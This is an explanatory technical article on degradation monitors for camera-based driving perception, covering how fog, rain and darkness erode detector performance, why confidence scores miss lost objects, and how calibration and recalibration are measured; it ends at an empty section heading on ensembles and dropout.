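# Degradation monitors for camera-based perception in fog, rain and low light

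## What is a degradation monitor, and what is an unannounced loss of perception?

A degradation monitor is a check that runs alongside a camera-based perception system and estimates, during operation, whether the rest of the machine can still rely on the camera's output. Driver-assistance systems and driverless vehicles use cameras to find other vehicles, pedestrians and lane markings. Fog, heavy rain, darkness and low sun remove part of the image these systems depend on, but the software keeps processing every image and passing on a list of objects, which may leave out objects that are present.

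An unannounced loss of perception occurs when perception no longer meets the requirements of the task and the system does not signal this. A degradation monitor is meant to signal the loss early enough for the driver or the vehicle to respond. Tesla's cars have such a monitor. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), a summary by the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, reports that in the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system missed common conditions that impaired its cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash.

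### From image to boxes

The detector is a neural network that finds objects, trained on images in which people marked the cars, pedestrians and cyclists. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (Zhang, Carballo and colleagues, 2021) describes object detection as determining whether objects of certain classes are present in an image and then giving the size of each with a rectangle, called a bounding box. The detector also gives each box a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the system discards every box that scores below a threshold chosen by the designer. In a conventional design, the planning software that decides when to steer and brake receives only the remaining boxes.

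Researchers check the boxes by comparing them with boxes drawn by people. A reported box counts as correct if it overlaps a hand-drawn one closely enough. For cars, the usual rule on one widely used benchmark is an overlap of at least 70% (Ceccarelli and Secci, 2020, *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*). A reported box that matches no hand-drawn box is a false detection, and an object with no matching reported box is a miss.

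Misses are harder to catch than false detections while the vehicle is moving. *Image Quality Dependent Degradation for AI Systems* (2026) explains that an additional sensor can verify only objects that the detector has reported. A radar could still expose a miss by finding the object independently, but a vehicle that relies on cameras alone lacks this check.

### Scoring a detector

A made-up street scene is enough to show how the common scores work. It contains five cars, and the detector produces six boxes.

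| Confidence score | Does the box match a car? |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes |
| 0.90 | yes |
| 0.70 | no |
| 0.60 | yes |
| 0.40 | no |
| 0.30 | yes |

The fifth car has no box at all. With the threshold at 0.5, four boxes survive and three of them are correct.

Recall is the share of the objects present that the detector reports, here 3 of 5, or 0.60. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, here 3 of 4, or 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.67. It drops sharply if either precision or recall does.

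These three numbers hold for only one threshold. Mean average precision (mAP) covers all thresholds. For each class of object, it averages the precision over a series of evenly spaced recall levels, then takes the mean over the classes. In the example, precision is 1.00 up to a recall of 0.4, then 0.75 up to 0.6 and 0.67 up to 0.8. Beyond 0.8 it counts as zero, because the detector misses the fifth car at every threshold. The average precision for cars is therefore 0.68, and if it were 0.48 for pedestrians, the mAP over the two classes would be 0.58.

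AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a score separates two groups. It is the probability that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other. With four correct boxes and two false ones as the groups, there are eight pairs of one correct and one false box. The correct box has the higher confidence in five of them, so the AUROC is 0.63, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. For a degradation monitor, the groups are degraded and adequate images, and the score is the monitor's output.

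The fifth car does not affect that AUROC because it has no box and so no confidence score. Ten more cars like it would not change the figure either. Only boxes get confidence scores, which is one reason confidence is a poor warning of misses.

Now suppose that fog lowers every score by 0.15. The car at 0.60 drops to 0.45 and disappears from the output, recall falls to 0.40, and the planning software receives three boxes with no indication that one is missing. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would recover that car without adding a false detection. Lowering it further to 0.1 would also recover the car that now scores 0.15, but it would let in the false box at 0.25. Changing the threshold could not recover the fifth car. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) investigates whether a separate threshold for each kind of weather can recover the recall that a fixed detector loses, and how many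 false detections this would add.

None of these scores accounts for where an object is, so a false detection of a distant pedestrian counts the same as one of a pedestrian just in front of the camera. *Image Quality Dependent Degradation for AI Systems* notes that the distant one is less critical.

Computing any of the scores takes labelled images, and four public collections recur in research on degraded cameras:

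- KITTI consists of street scenes recorded from a vehicle driving around the German city of Karlsruhe, with 7,481 labelled images, to which researchers often add artificial fog, blur or dirt.
- BDD100K is a general driving collection in which bad conditions are a minority: *ACDC* (2021) counts only 1,346 images showing fog, night, rain or snow among the 10,000 that have a class label for every pixel.
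- ACDC contains 1,000 images each of fog, rain and snow and 1,006 of night, all from Switzerland according to *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), and pairs them with views of the same places in normal conditions.
- DAWN holds real traffic images in fog, rain, snow and sand.

### Four combinations of camera and monitor

A camera in fog counts as degraded here only if perception fails to meet a requirement. *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (2026) sets the requirement as a minimum F1 score for vehicles. It keeps the labelled scenes fixed, varies weather and lighting together, and maps the combinations in which each detector still reaches the minimum. It also examines how often a decision would be reversed if it were based on the map made for a different detector. Whether perception is adequate therefore depends on the camera, the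 detector and the task together. The same mist may leave perception adequate for parking but not for motorway driving, where the detector has to find vehicles much further away.

Once the requirement is set, at any moment the camera is either adequate or degraded, and the monitor is either silent or raising an alarm.

| | Monitor silent | Monitor raises alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **Camera adequate** | Normal operation | False alarm: the vehicle slows or hands over control without need |
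| **Camera degraded** | Missed alarm: the loss is unannounced and the vehicle carries on | Correct alarm: a fallback can begin |

A false alarm can cause needless braking, and drivers who get many of them have reason to stop paying attention. A missed alarm is worse because nothing changes. The vehicle keeps its speed, and the short list of objects looks the same as the list from an empty road. The monitor's silence can even add to the danger if the designers relied on the monitor when they allowed the vehicle to go faster or the driver to relax. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks Tesla for the number of cases in each of the four cells. One cell isn't enough to judge a monitor, because it could avoid missed alarms by always raising an alarm, or avoid false alarms by never raising one.

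*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis et al., 2004) divides failures into signaled and unsignaled ones. It notes that the detecting mechanism can itself fail, either by signaling a loss that has not occurred or by not signaling one that has. In these terms, an unannounced loss of perception is an unsignaled failure. It differs from what the paper calls a "silent failure", in which the system delivers no output at all. A completely dead camera is fairly easy to notice, but a loss of perception in fog is harder to notice because the system keeps producing output.

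### Three causes of loss

A camera can stop being useful because a part breaks, something blocks or dirties the lens, or conditions exceed what a working camera and its detector can handle.

Failures of camera components are the best documented. Ceccarelli and Secci examined each component of a vehicle camera, from the lens to the image processor that turns raw sensor data into a picture, to identify how it could fail and how the failure would affect the image. Some failures leave no image, for example when the image processor stops responding or water gets into the electronics. Others alter the image, causing dead pixels, stripes, wrong colours or noise that the processor should have removed.

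A camera's lens can be blocked while its electronics work normally. Ceccarelli and Secci list dirt, ice, condensation and raindrops, all of which block or distort light before it reaches the sensor. Wiping or heating the lens often fixes the problem, although dirt on an inner lens takes longer to remove and sometimes needs a specialist.

In fog or low sun, a clean, working camera may still record too little information for the detector to work with. NHTSA reserves the term "reduced visibility conditions" for conditions the vehicle cannot overcome by itself, such as airborne obscurants that keep the system from classifying objects properly. By contrast, the vehicle may be able to handle ordinary rain with wipers, darkness with headlights, and some light sources with exposure compensation.

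The causes overlap on the road. A rainstorm puts drops on the lens and water in the air that obscures the view, and both make the detector miss objects. The difference still matters for the response, because washing the lens removes only the drops.

Ordinary hardware diagnostics check for broken parts. *MIPI CSE Adds Functional Safety to Automotive Image Sensor Data Streams*, from the MIPI Alliance, an industry group that specifies camera interfaces, describes three such checks on the link between the image sensor and the vehicle's computer. A checksum, a number calculated from the image data, detects data corrupted in transit. A frame counter detects lost or repeated images. A message counter serves as a timeout and detects stalled transmissions.

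A foggy image passes all three checks. The sensor captures a grey picture, the checksum matches, and the frames arrive in order and on time. The checks are working correctly, because they test whether the computer received what the sensor recorded. Images taken through a muddy or scratched lens also pass, so link checks don't cover every broken part. Ceccarelli and Secci mention other diagnostics that fill some of the gaps. Electronics in the camera can find dead pixels, and software can easily recognise an image that is entirely black or entirely white. Most fog, rain and dusk degrade an image much less than that.

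Two international standards for road vehicles make a similar distinction. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions of electronic systems, and ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018) does not address their nominal performance. ISO 21448, published as *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise when a system's specification or performance is insufficient, and it leaves faults to ISO 26262. ISO 21448 therefore covers a detector that misses a pedestrian in fog even though every component is working.

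Other established methods can detect more than broken parts, for example by comparing sensors or watching for a drop in the detector's performance. Aher (2026) argues in *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis* that these methods are reactive because they detect a problem only once disagreement, instability or lost accuracy is measurable, by which time the vehicle may have lost valuable reaction time. How much earlier a monitor can act has to be measured, and it varies with the method and the weather.

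### Who acts on the alarm

The purpose of an alarm depends on who is driving. The industry sorts automation into levels from 0 to 5, and the table of levels in ISO (2022) assigns each task to the driver or the system. At Level 2, which is driver assistance, the system steers and controls the speed while the driver watches the road and takes over when something goes wrong, so the alarm goes to the driver. At Level 3, the system also watches the road, but a person must be ready to take over. Levels 4 and 5 are driverless operation. The system does all of these tasks itself, within a limited set of conditions at Level 4 and without such limits at Level 5, so an alarm is useful only if the vehicle can act on it.

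An alarm for a person has to come early enough for someone who is looking elsewhere to look up, understand the situation and brake. A Level 2 driver who watches the road as required would hardly need the alarm, but ISO does not count on drivers doing so. It gives a driver who falls asleep while using a hands-free highway assistant as an example of misuse. NHTSA likewise writes that the drivers in the nine crashes in the Tesla inquiry may not have known that conditions had impaired the system.

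A driverless vehicle needs a planned response to camera degradation. The end point is what ISO calls a minimal risk condition, a state that reduces the risk when the vehicle cannot complete its trip, such as being stopped in a safe place. For moderate degradation, Aher proposes a longer following distance, less authority for the automation or a request for confirmation from other sensors. If the camera's state is critical, the response would be a warning to the driver, a handover or a manoeuvre to a minimal risk condition. The warning and handover are not possible in a vehicle without a driver.

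Simple rules can stand in for a monitor. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2021 that General Motors officially prohibited the use of Super Cruise, its Level 2 system, in rain, sleet, fog, ice and snow. Under a rule like this, the driver has to judge the weather. The University of Michigan's Mcity shuttle, a Level 4 vehicle, went out of service whenever its windscreen wipers had to run continuously. The wiper rule doesn't require an estimate of what the detector can still find, but it doesn't cover fog or low sun, and it takes the shuttle off the road in rain that its sensors might have handled. Such false alarms are a much smaller problem for a campus shuttle than for a car in fast traffic, where an unnecessary stop is itself dangerous.

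## What do fog, rain and low light take from an image, and from a detector?

A detector finds a car from differences in brightness and colour, such as a dark roofline against the sky. Fog reduces these differences, rain reduces some and distorts others, and darkness hides them in noise. Detectors vary in how much of this degradation they tolerate.

### Fog

Fog droplets deflect part of the light from a car out of its path to the camera. They also deflect daylight from elsewhere into the camera, which lays a pale veil over the car. Koschmieder's law adds the two effects for each pixel:

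I = J·t + A(1 − t), where t = exp(−βd)

I is the brightness that reaches the camera, J is the brightness the object would have in clear air, and A is the brightness of the fog as it appears near the horizon. The transmission t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. It falls as the distance d or the scattering coefficient β increases, and β is higher in denser fog.

To find the loss of contrast, take a car of brightness J₁ in front of a wall of brightness J₂ at nearly the same distance. Both have the same t, so subtracting one equation from the other removes the veil:

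I₁ − I₂ = (J₁ − J₂)·t

Fog shrinks the difference between the car and the wall to t times its original value. The difference between the car and the bare fog behind it shrinks in the same way, since I₁ − A = (J₁ − A)·t.

Meteorological optical range is the distance d at which transmission, t = exp(−βd), falls to 0.05, where β is the extinction coefficient. This distance is −ln(0.05)/β, or about 3/β. If the range is 100 m, β is about 0.03 per metre. For a car at 50 m, t = exp(−1.5) = 0.22, so the car keeps 22% of its contrast. At 25 m it would keep 47%, and at 100 m only 5%.

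Suppose the car has a pixel value of 40, the wall 100 and the fog 200, on the usual scale of 0 to 255. In clear air, the car and wall are 60 levels apart. In this fog, their values are 164 and 178 at 50 m, and 192 and 195 at 100 m. Software can stretch the 3-level difference at 100 m back to 60, but this also amplifies the sensor's noise twentyfold.

The system must detect an obstacle while the vehicle still has room to stop. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, a study from the US standards institute NIST, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) calculate stopping distance as the braking distance plus the distance covered during a one-second reaction. At 48 km/h (30 mph), this gives 26 m on dry asphalt and 51 m on wet. In fog with a 100 m range, a system on the wet road must detect a stationary car with about 22% of its contrast remaining. At 110 km/h, the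 stopping distance is 95 m on a dry road, and only 6% of the contrast remains at that distance in the same fog.

*Estimating Fog Parameters from a Sequence of Stereo Images* (Ding, Mota and colleagues, 2025) applies the law only to daytime fog, mist and haze, because the particles in rain and snow vary too much in space and time. Real fog is patchy too, so the paper assumes a constant β only for the stretch of road around the vehicle. It also points out that the law holds for the light itself, but nearly all earlier work applies it to stored pixel values, as the example above does. Most cameras apply gamma correction, a non-linear adjustment of brightness, before saving an image, and ignoring it biases the estimate of β. Such errors matter for visibility estimators, which estimate fog density from the image.

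### Rain

Rain affects the image in the air, on the glass, behind other vehicles and on the road surface.

A raindrop falling close to the camera leaves a streak in the image. The streak's length depends on the drop's speed and the exposure time, according to *GSRAIN* (2026), which describes a way of adding artificial rain to driving scenes. A drop falling at 8 m/s travels 4 cm during a 5-millisecond exposure. Most drops are too far away to fill a pixel, and together they act like thin fog. Tremblay, Halder and colleagues (*Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather*, 2020) calculated that in rain of 50 mm per hour, only 1.24% of drops cover a pixel or more in a stationary camera like KITTI's.

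The fog-like part of the rain model uses a transmission of exp(−0.312·R^0.67·d), where R is the rainfall rate in millimetres per hour and d is the distance in kilometres. At 50 mm per hour, a violent downpour, a car 50 m away keeps 81% of its contrast, and the optical range is about 700 m. Falling rain therefore removes far less contrast than the fog in the example above.

*Windshield Integration of Thermal and Color Fusion for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024) describes a droplet on the windscreen as an unwanted lens that destroys sharpness in one part of the image. Zhang and colleagues note that a single drop in the wrong place can disable a camera. Condensation or an uneven film of water smears a larger area. *Occluded nuScenes* (2025) imitates these effects with directional blur and overlaid droplets, which lower sharpness and local contrast but leave the layout of the scene intact.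 Unlike a streak of falling rain, which is gone by the next frame, a drop on the glass can hide the same part of the view until a wiper or the airflow removes it.

Tyres throw up water from the road as spray, which hangs behind each vehicle in a dense cloud. It can obscure the car directly ahead while the rest of the scene stays clear, and it can continue after the rain has stopped. The wet road also reflects headlamps, tail lamps and whole vehicles. Zhang and colleagues warn that a single camera, which doesn't measure depth, can hardly tell a clear reflection from a real object.

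Tremblay and colleagues provide some evidence that falling water is not the main problem. They tested YOLOv2, an older detector, on real driving images from nuScenes. The rainy images were dark and overcast, with blurred drops on the lens but no visible falling rain, yet mAP fell by about half (from 32.5% to 16.3% in the article's text, and from 24.7% to 11.1% in one of its tables). They also added a simulated storm of 200 mm per hour to KITTI images, with streaks and haze but no wet surfaces or lens drops, and six detectors lost about 12% to 30%. The two tests used different detectors and streets, and the real rainy images came from only 15 scenes, so the gap can't be attributed to lens drops and wet surfaces alone.

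The researchers also used a neural network to make clear nuScenes images look as if they were taken on a wet, gloomy day, without adding falling rain. YOLOv2 did about as badly on these images as in simulated rain of 100 mm per hour. The network that altered the images also blurred them, because it had learned from photographs with drops on the lens, and this may account for part of the loss.

### Low light

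Light arrives as separate photons at random moments. If a pixel collects N photons on average, the count varies by about √N between exposures, so the signal-to-noise ratio is N/√N, or √N. A pixel that collects 10,000 photons has a ratio of 100, and one that collects 100 photons has a ratio of 10. At 100 photons, a coat that is 10% darker than the wall behind it differs from the wall by 10 photons, about the same as the noise. Averaging neighbouring pixels reduces the noise but also removes detail, so small and distant objects are affected most.

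The camera's electronics also add noise. *Robust Scene Inference under Noise-Blur Dual Corruptions* (Goyal, Lalonde and colleagues, 2022) includes readout noise, which arises when the sensor's signal is converted into numbers, and dark current, a false signal caused by heat. With readout noise σ and a dark-current contribution D, the signal-to-noise ratio for N photons becomes N/√(N + σ² + D). (The paper uses the square of this ratio.) For 10 photons and a σ of 5, the ratio is at most 1.7, compared with 3.2 from photon noise alone. Quality therefore falls faster in very dark parts of the image than it would under the square-root rule.

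A longer exposure collects more photons but blurs anything that moves. Going from 5 to 20 milliseconds quadruples the light and doubles the signal-to-noise ratio when photon noise dominates. But a cyclist crossing at 5 m/s moves 10 cm during the longer exposure instead of 2.5 cm, enough to smear an arm or a wheel rim. Goyal and colleagues propose running the detector on several exposures and combining the results, because short exposures keep moving objects sharp and long exposures bring out faint, stationary objects.

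In low light, sometimes no single exposure keeps both noise and blur acceptably low. *Imaging for All-Day Wearable Smart Glasses* (2025) estimates that, given how much wearers move their heads, noise or blur would severely degrade almost all images taken at 50 lux, the light level of a typical family room. A car moves differently, but many lit streets are darker than 50 lux.

Low sun causes the opposite problem by exposing pixels to more light than they can hold. The sensor records everything above that limit as the same white, and later processing cannot restore the differences.

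### What detectors lose

*Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* measures how these losses affect detection. Its method, ALONSO, uses software to estimate the distance to every part of the scene in labelled KITTI images, then adds fog, darkness, rain, falling snow or snow on the ground, each at nine levels from 0 to 1. Fog at level 0.5 has a β of 0.03 per metre, the same as in the 100 m example. Combining up to three factors at once, but never rain with falling snow, gives 4,201 conditions.

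The researchers ran three detectors without retraining them and required an F1 of at least 0.65 for vehicles, the highest multiple of 0.05 that all three reached on the unedited images.

| Detector | F1 on unedited images | F1 with fog at 0.5 and darkness at 1.0 | Conditions that meet the requirement, of 4,201 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | 0.782 | 0.643 | 3,007 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.734 | 0.663 | 2,266 |
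| RT-DETR-L | 0.699 | 0.667 | 489 |

At these levels of fog and darkness, YOLO11s was the only detector to fail, despite having the best score in clear weather. Its score fell by 0.139, while RT-DETR-L's fell by 0.032. A clear-weather ranking may therefore not hold in a particular kind of bad weather. Such reversals are uncommon, though, and YOLO11s failed here by only 0.007. Overall, it met the requirement in 769 conditions where Faster R-CNN didn't, and the opposite was true in only 28.

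Testing every combination of three factors takes 729 runs per detector. ALONSO reduces this with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that uses the tested settings to estimate the score at untested ones and how uncertain each estimate is. After each run, it picks the setting that should most reduce uncertainty about which conditions pass. In the three-factor cases that contained both passes and failures, it stopped after 69 runs on average. In 188 of 190 trials, it had by then wrongly passed at most 5% of the failing conditions and wrongly failed at most 5% of the passing ones. In the other two, it missed one of 6 failing conditions and one of 13, so a short test can miss a small region of failure.

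The researchers also tested how well a map made for one detector worked for another. For conditions between the grid points, a detector's own map was wrong 0.95% of the time, while another detector's map was wrong 34.50% of the time. A shared map, adjusted for each detector's overall score, was still wrong 12.32% of the time for the same number of runs, because detectors also differ in how they respond to fog relative to darkness. A degradation monitor's alarm threshold therefore has to be based on tests of the detector in the car, and an update to that detector could make the threshold wrong.

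A map also has to work on new scenes. ALONSO predicted the map for an unseen frame from a clear image of it and from tests on other frames of the same drive. Its predictions were correct for 77.76% of conditions, compared with 66.00% when using the drive's average, and four tests on the new frame raised this to 81.95%. Even after those tests, it wrongly passed 16.08% of the conditions in which the detector failed, and a monitor with that error rate would give no warning in those cases.

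These figures depend on having tested frames from almost the same place. The simplest version of the method, which copies the verdicts from the most similar tested frame, was wrong 24.12% of the time when the researchers withheld scattered frames. When they withheld a continuous stretch of the drive, it was wrong 38.72% of the time, slightly worse than the 37.80% for the drive's average.

This is difficult partly because a verdict can change between consecutive frames. In one example, three frames each contained four vehicles, with fog and darkness both set to 0.25. YOLO11s found two vehicles, then one, then two, with no false detections, so F1 fell from 0.67 to 0.40 and then returned to 0.67. It detected the nearest parked car only in the first frame. The weather settings didn't change, so a monitor that measured only the weather would have given all three frames the same verdict.

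### What edited and simulated weather leaves out

Vassilev and colleagues used CARLA, a driving simulator, to test a car approaching a stop sign at 48 km/h. They varied the cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction, with the sign either clear or partly hidden. The first round covered 972 combinations. The average confidence of five detectors had to reach 0.75 before the car was 25.55 m from the sign, the car's stopping distance on a dry road. Among the weather factors, fog density and sun height had the strongest effect.

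That ranking depends partly on the ranges the researchers chose. The sun went from high in the sky to below the horizon, while rain in the first round stopped at two-thirds of the simulator's maximum. The researchers also measured how confident the detector was in a single sign and how much that confidence varied, not the share of vehicles or pedestrians it missed. Weather wasn't the main cause of the worst examples from the first round. With a parked ambulance partly hiding the sign, average confidence passed 0.75 at about 13.5 m in clear weather and at about 12.5 m on a rainy night.

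Two tests with a real car, in which a person partly blocked the sign, produced similar lapses. In the test at 40 km/h (25 mph), all five detectors gave the sign near-zero confidence until the car was inside its stopping distance of 19 m. Since all five missed the sign at the same time, agreement between detectors does not prove that the view is clear.

Photographs of real bad weather support the result for darkness but not the one for fog. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) found in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* that mAP on ACDC images fell by 50–63% at night and 19–35% in rain, but by no more than 3% in fog. This doesn't show that dense fog is harmless, because their clear-weather baseline came from a different dataset, BDD100K, and they grouped the images by type of weather, not by fog density.

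*A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (Mohamed and Huang, 2026) reports that many earlier methods of making artificial fog took distances from laser scanners with limited range, which often left distant parts of the scene completely clear. Some methods also tinted the fog blue or green. In the paper's experiments, detectors first trained on artificial fog and then adjusted to real fog with standard settings retained patterns from the artificial images that lowered their performance. Faster adjustment reduced the problem and improved performance by up to 0.0117 mAP over training on real fog alone.

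Darkening a daytime photograph doesn't by itself add photon noise, headlamp glare or the blur of a long exposure. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that CARLA simplifies weather and that its images stay sharp at speeds where a real camera's would blur. ALONSO's edits cover the air, the light and the road surface, but not drops on the lens. An edited image also keeps the traffic of a clear day, although Mohamed and Huang note that fewer vehicles and pedestrians are out in fog.

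Controlled image edits remain the best way to compare detectors on identical scenes, because on a real road the traffic changes along with the weather. They are weaker evidence for an absolute limit, such as the optical range below which a vehicle must slow down. *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* leaves open whether its maps hold in natural weather on a new route.

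## Why can a detector stay confident when it can no longer see?

A detector gives confidence scores only to the boxes it reports, so its average confidence can rise while it is losing objects. Suppose it finds all ten cars on a road in clear air. The three nearest score 0.97 each and the seven further away score 0.70 each, for an average of 0.78. Fog then hides the seven distant cars, and the detector correctly reports the other three at 0.95 each. Average confidence has risen to 0.95 and precision is still 1.00, but recall has fallen from 1.00 to 0.30. A monitor that raises an alarm when average confidence drops would not detect this failure.

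Fog tends to hide distant objects first, and once their confidence scores drop below the threshold, they no longer count towards the average confidence. If the system discards every box that scores below 0.5, the average of the remaining boxes can't be lower than 0.5, no matter how many objects are missing.

The network scores many more candidate boxes than it reports, so a missed car may still have a candidate with a low score. Or it may have none. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* ran the detector YOLOv8x with a threshold of just 0.001, and 11–18% of the labelled objects still had no matching box. Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença (2026), in *Generalization Under Scrutiny*, a survey of detectors used outside their training conditions, express the problem as an equation:

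P(y | x) = ∫ P(y | b, x) P(b | x) db

The detector first proposes a set of candidate boxes b from the image x, then classifies and adjusts them to produce the final output y. If the first step proposes no box where there is a car, the second step cannot detect the car, however much it is improved.

A detector also gives no score to parts of the image it treats as empty. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (Riedlinger, Maag and Gottschalk, 2025) explains that training treats everything outside the labelled boxes as background and doesn't teach the detector to estimate the probability that an area is free of objects. The paper's alternative model learns an intensity, the expected number of object centres per unit of image area. If the intensity adds up to Λ over a region, the probability that the region contains no object centre is exp(−Λ), which is 95% for Λ = 0.05 and 61% for Λ =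 0.5. The model's probabilities for image regions were well calibrated in the paper's tests. But the model learns the intensity from training images, so unfamiliar weather could make these probabilities wrong too.

### Scores learned in clear weather

The network calculates a number z for each candidate box and converts it to a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + exp(−z)). A z of 0 gives 0.5, and a z of 2.94 gives 0.95. Training pushes the score towards 1 for boxes that match a labelled object and towards 0 for the rest. On images like the training images, the score can then be a fair guide to whether a box is correct.

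Fog creates a distribution shift. If all the training images show clear days, nothing in training determines how far z should fall when half the contrast is gone. The network applies the same calculation as before, and a patch that still looks enough like a car keeps its high score. The network can also make the opposite error and give a pedestrian's candidate a score close to 0, which is harder to notice because the system then discards the candidate.

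*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) collects several explanations for overconfidence. One concerns the functions made of straight-line pieces that many networks use between layers. Far from the training data, z can keep growing in a straight line as the input becomes stranger, so the score approaches 0 or 1 instead of settling near 0.5. It isn't clear how well this explanation applies to fog, which makes images duller rather than more extreme. Lane also cites evidence that a network's structure affects calibration more than its size, and that some recent networks are among the best calibrated, so overconfidence, though common, is not inevitable.

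### Calibration error

A detector is well calibrated if its confidence matches the share of its boxes that are correct. If ten boxes each score 0.7 and seven are correct, their calibration is perfect, even though three are false detections. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch. It sorts the boxes into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share of correct boxes in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more boxes:

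ECE = Σ (nₘ/N) · |accₘ − confₘ|

N is the total number of boxes, and nₘ is the number in bin m. For that bin, confₘ is the average confidence and accₘ is the share of boxes that are correct, which for a detector is the precision.

In the made-up street scene with five cars and six boxes, four boxes score above 0.5, with an average confidence of 0.79 and a precision of 0.75. The other two have an average confidence of 0.35, and one of them is correct. The gaps between confidence and precision are about 0.04 and 0.15, so the ECE with these two bins is 0.075. The fifth car has no box, so it doesn't enter the calculation. In the fog example, the three cars still detected give an ECE of 0.05. Raising their scores to 1.00 would reduce the ECE to zero, but the detector would still miss the other seven cars.

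Researchers have known about this gap for several years. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) was an early attempt to adapt the measure to detectors, and also accounted for each box's position and size. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) pointed out that scoring only correct and false boxes ignores the detector's background predictions, which include its misses. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) reports that Kuzucu and colleagues also criticised the usual evaluation for neglecting missed objects.

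### Five detectors in bad weather

Mahin and colleagues trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K. They then measured detection and calibration, without further training, on real images of fog, rain, snow and night from ACDC.

| Detector | mAP, clear | Fall in mAP at night | ECE, clear | ECE, fog | ECE, rain | ECE, snow | ECE, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.602 | 57.5% | 0.016 | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.014 |
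| YOLOv8m | 0.670 | 52.8% | 0.020 | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0.017 | 0.014 |
| YOLO11m | 0.682 | 53.6% | 0.021 | 0.019 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.559 | 50.4% | 0.202 | 0.244 | 0.284 | 0.237 | 0.256 |
| DETR | 0.280 | 62.9% | 0.438 | 0.531 | 0.548 | 0.539 | 0.579 |

The three YOLO detectors lost more than half their mAP at night, but their calibration error was slightly lower than in clear weather. In fog, DETR's mAP fell by only 3%, but its calibration error rose by 0.09. Calibration error is therefore a poor stand-in for detection performance. Calculating it also requires labelled images, so a moving car couldn't use it as an alarm.

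YOLOv8m's pedestrian results resemble the ten-car example. From clear days to night, recall fell from 0.54 to 0.32, while precision rose from 0.74 to 0.78. The detector found far fewer pedestrians, but a slightly larger share of its boxes were correct. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* cites a similar result from Oksuz and colleagues (2023), who tested a version of Faster R-CNN on driving images from a dataset it was not trained on. About 13% of its boxes were wrong, but it missed 58% of the objects.

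The size of the night-time fall in mAP should be interpreted with care because the score gives four classes equal weight, while the night images contain 2,000 cars and 829 people but only 57 buses and 22 trucks. YOLO11m's average over cars and people alone fell by 27%, about half the fall in the table. DETR, which had the largest fall, was already weak in clear weather. The switch from BDD100K to ACDC may also account for some of the fall.

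The YOLO detectors' low calibration error may also come partly from boxes that score too low for any system to use. If 97 boxes score 0.01 and are all false, and three score 0.95 and are all correct, the ECE is 0.011. If the three confident boxes were also false, the ECE would still be only 0.038, because the other 97 dominate the average. Mahin and colleagues don't state the lowest score they included, so we can't tell from their figures how well calibrated the confident boxes were.

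### Recalibration

The simplest fix adjusts the scores after training, using a set of labelled images. Temperature scaling divides z by a constant T. With T = 2, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.81. Platt scaling multiplies z by one constant and adds another. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases and maps each range of scores to the share of boxes that were correct.

These methods don't add boxes, and in normal use they don't move a lower-scoring box above a higher-scoring one. Temperature scaling leaves a score of exactly 0.5 unchanged, so a system with a threshold of 0.5 would report the same boxes before and after. Separate corrections for each class can change whether, say, a car ranks above a pedestrian, but they don't recover objects the detector missed.

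Recalibration also tends to work best on familiar images. *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios* (2020) found that image classifiers recalibrated with standard methods had very low calibration errors on familiar images but became more overconfident as the images changed. Fitting the recalibration on deliberately altered images helped. *Multiclass Confidence and Localization Calibration for Object Detection* (2023) found that detectors were poorly calibrated on both familiar and unfamiliar images.

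Some researchers tried building calibration into training instead. *Cal-DETR* (2023) reduced one detector's calibration error by 4.4 percentage points on ordinary images and 1.9 on corrupted ones, and another's by 1.6 and 2.0. *Correctness Metric Matters* reports that Kuzucu and colleagues later beat Cal-DETR by more than 7 points on ordinary images with isotonic regression, which needs no retraining.

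Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, tested these corrections on a detector that combines images from six cameras to locate objects in three dimensions. They fitted the corrections on ordinary driving scenes and then applied artificial corruptions to the images. Without correction, the calibration error was 8.6% on ordinary scenes and 13.0% on corrupted ones. A single temperature for all classes reduced the error on corrupted scenes only to 12.3%, but a separate staircase correction for each class reduced it to 7.4%.

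The improvement from 13.0% to 7.4% is large for a correction fitted without any corrupted images. Beemelmanns and colleagues also measured how closely each candidate's internal features resembled those of correct detections in training, and lowered the confidence of unfamiliar candidates. This reduced the error slightly further, to 7.2%. On ordinary scenes, the class-by-class staircase left mAP unchanged at about 38.3%.

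*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* cites a result from Kuzucu and colleagues in which isotonic regression cut a detector's calibration error in fog from 18.5 to 10.0, on a measure that also accounts for box position. Fog still made the detector worse at locating objects.

### Ensembles and dropout

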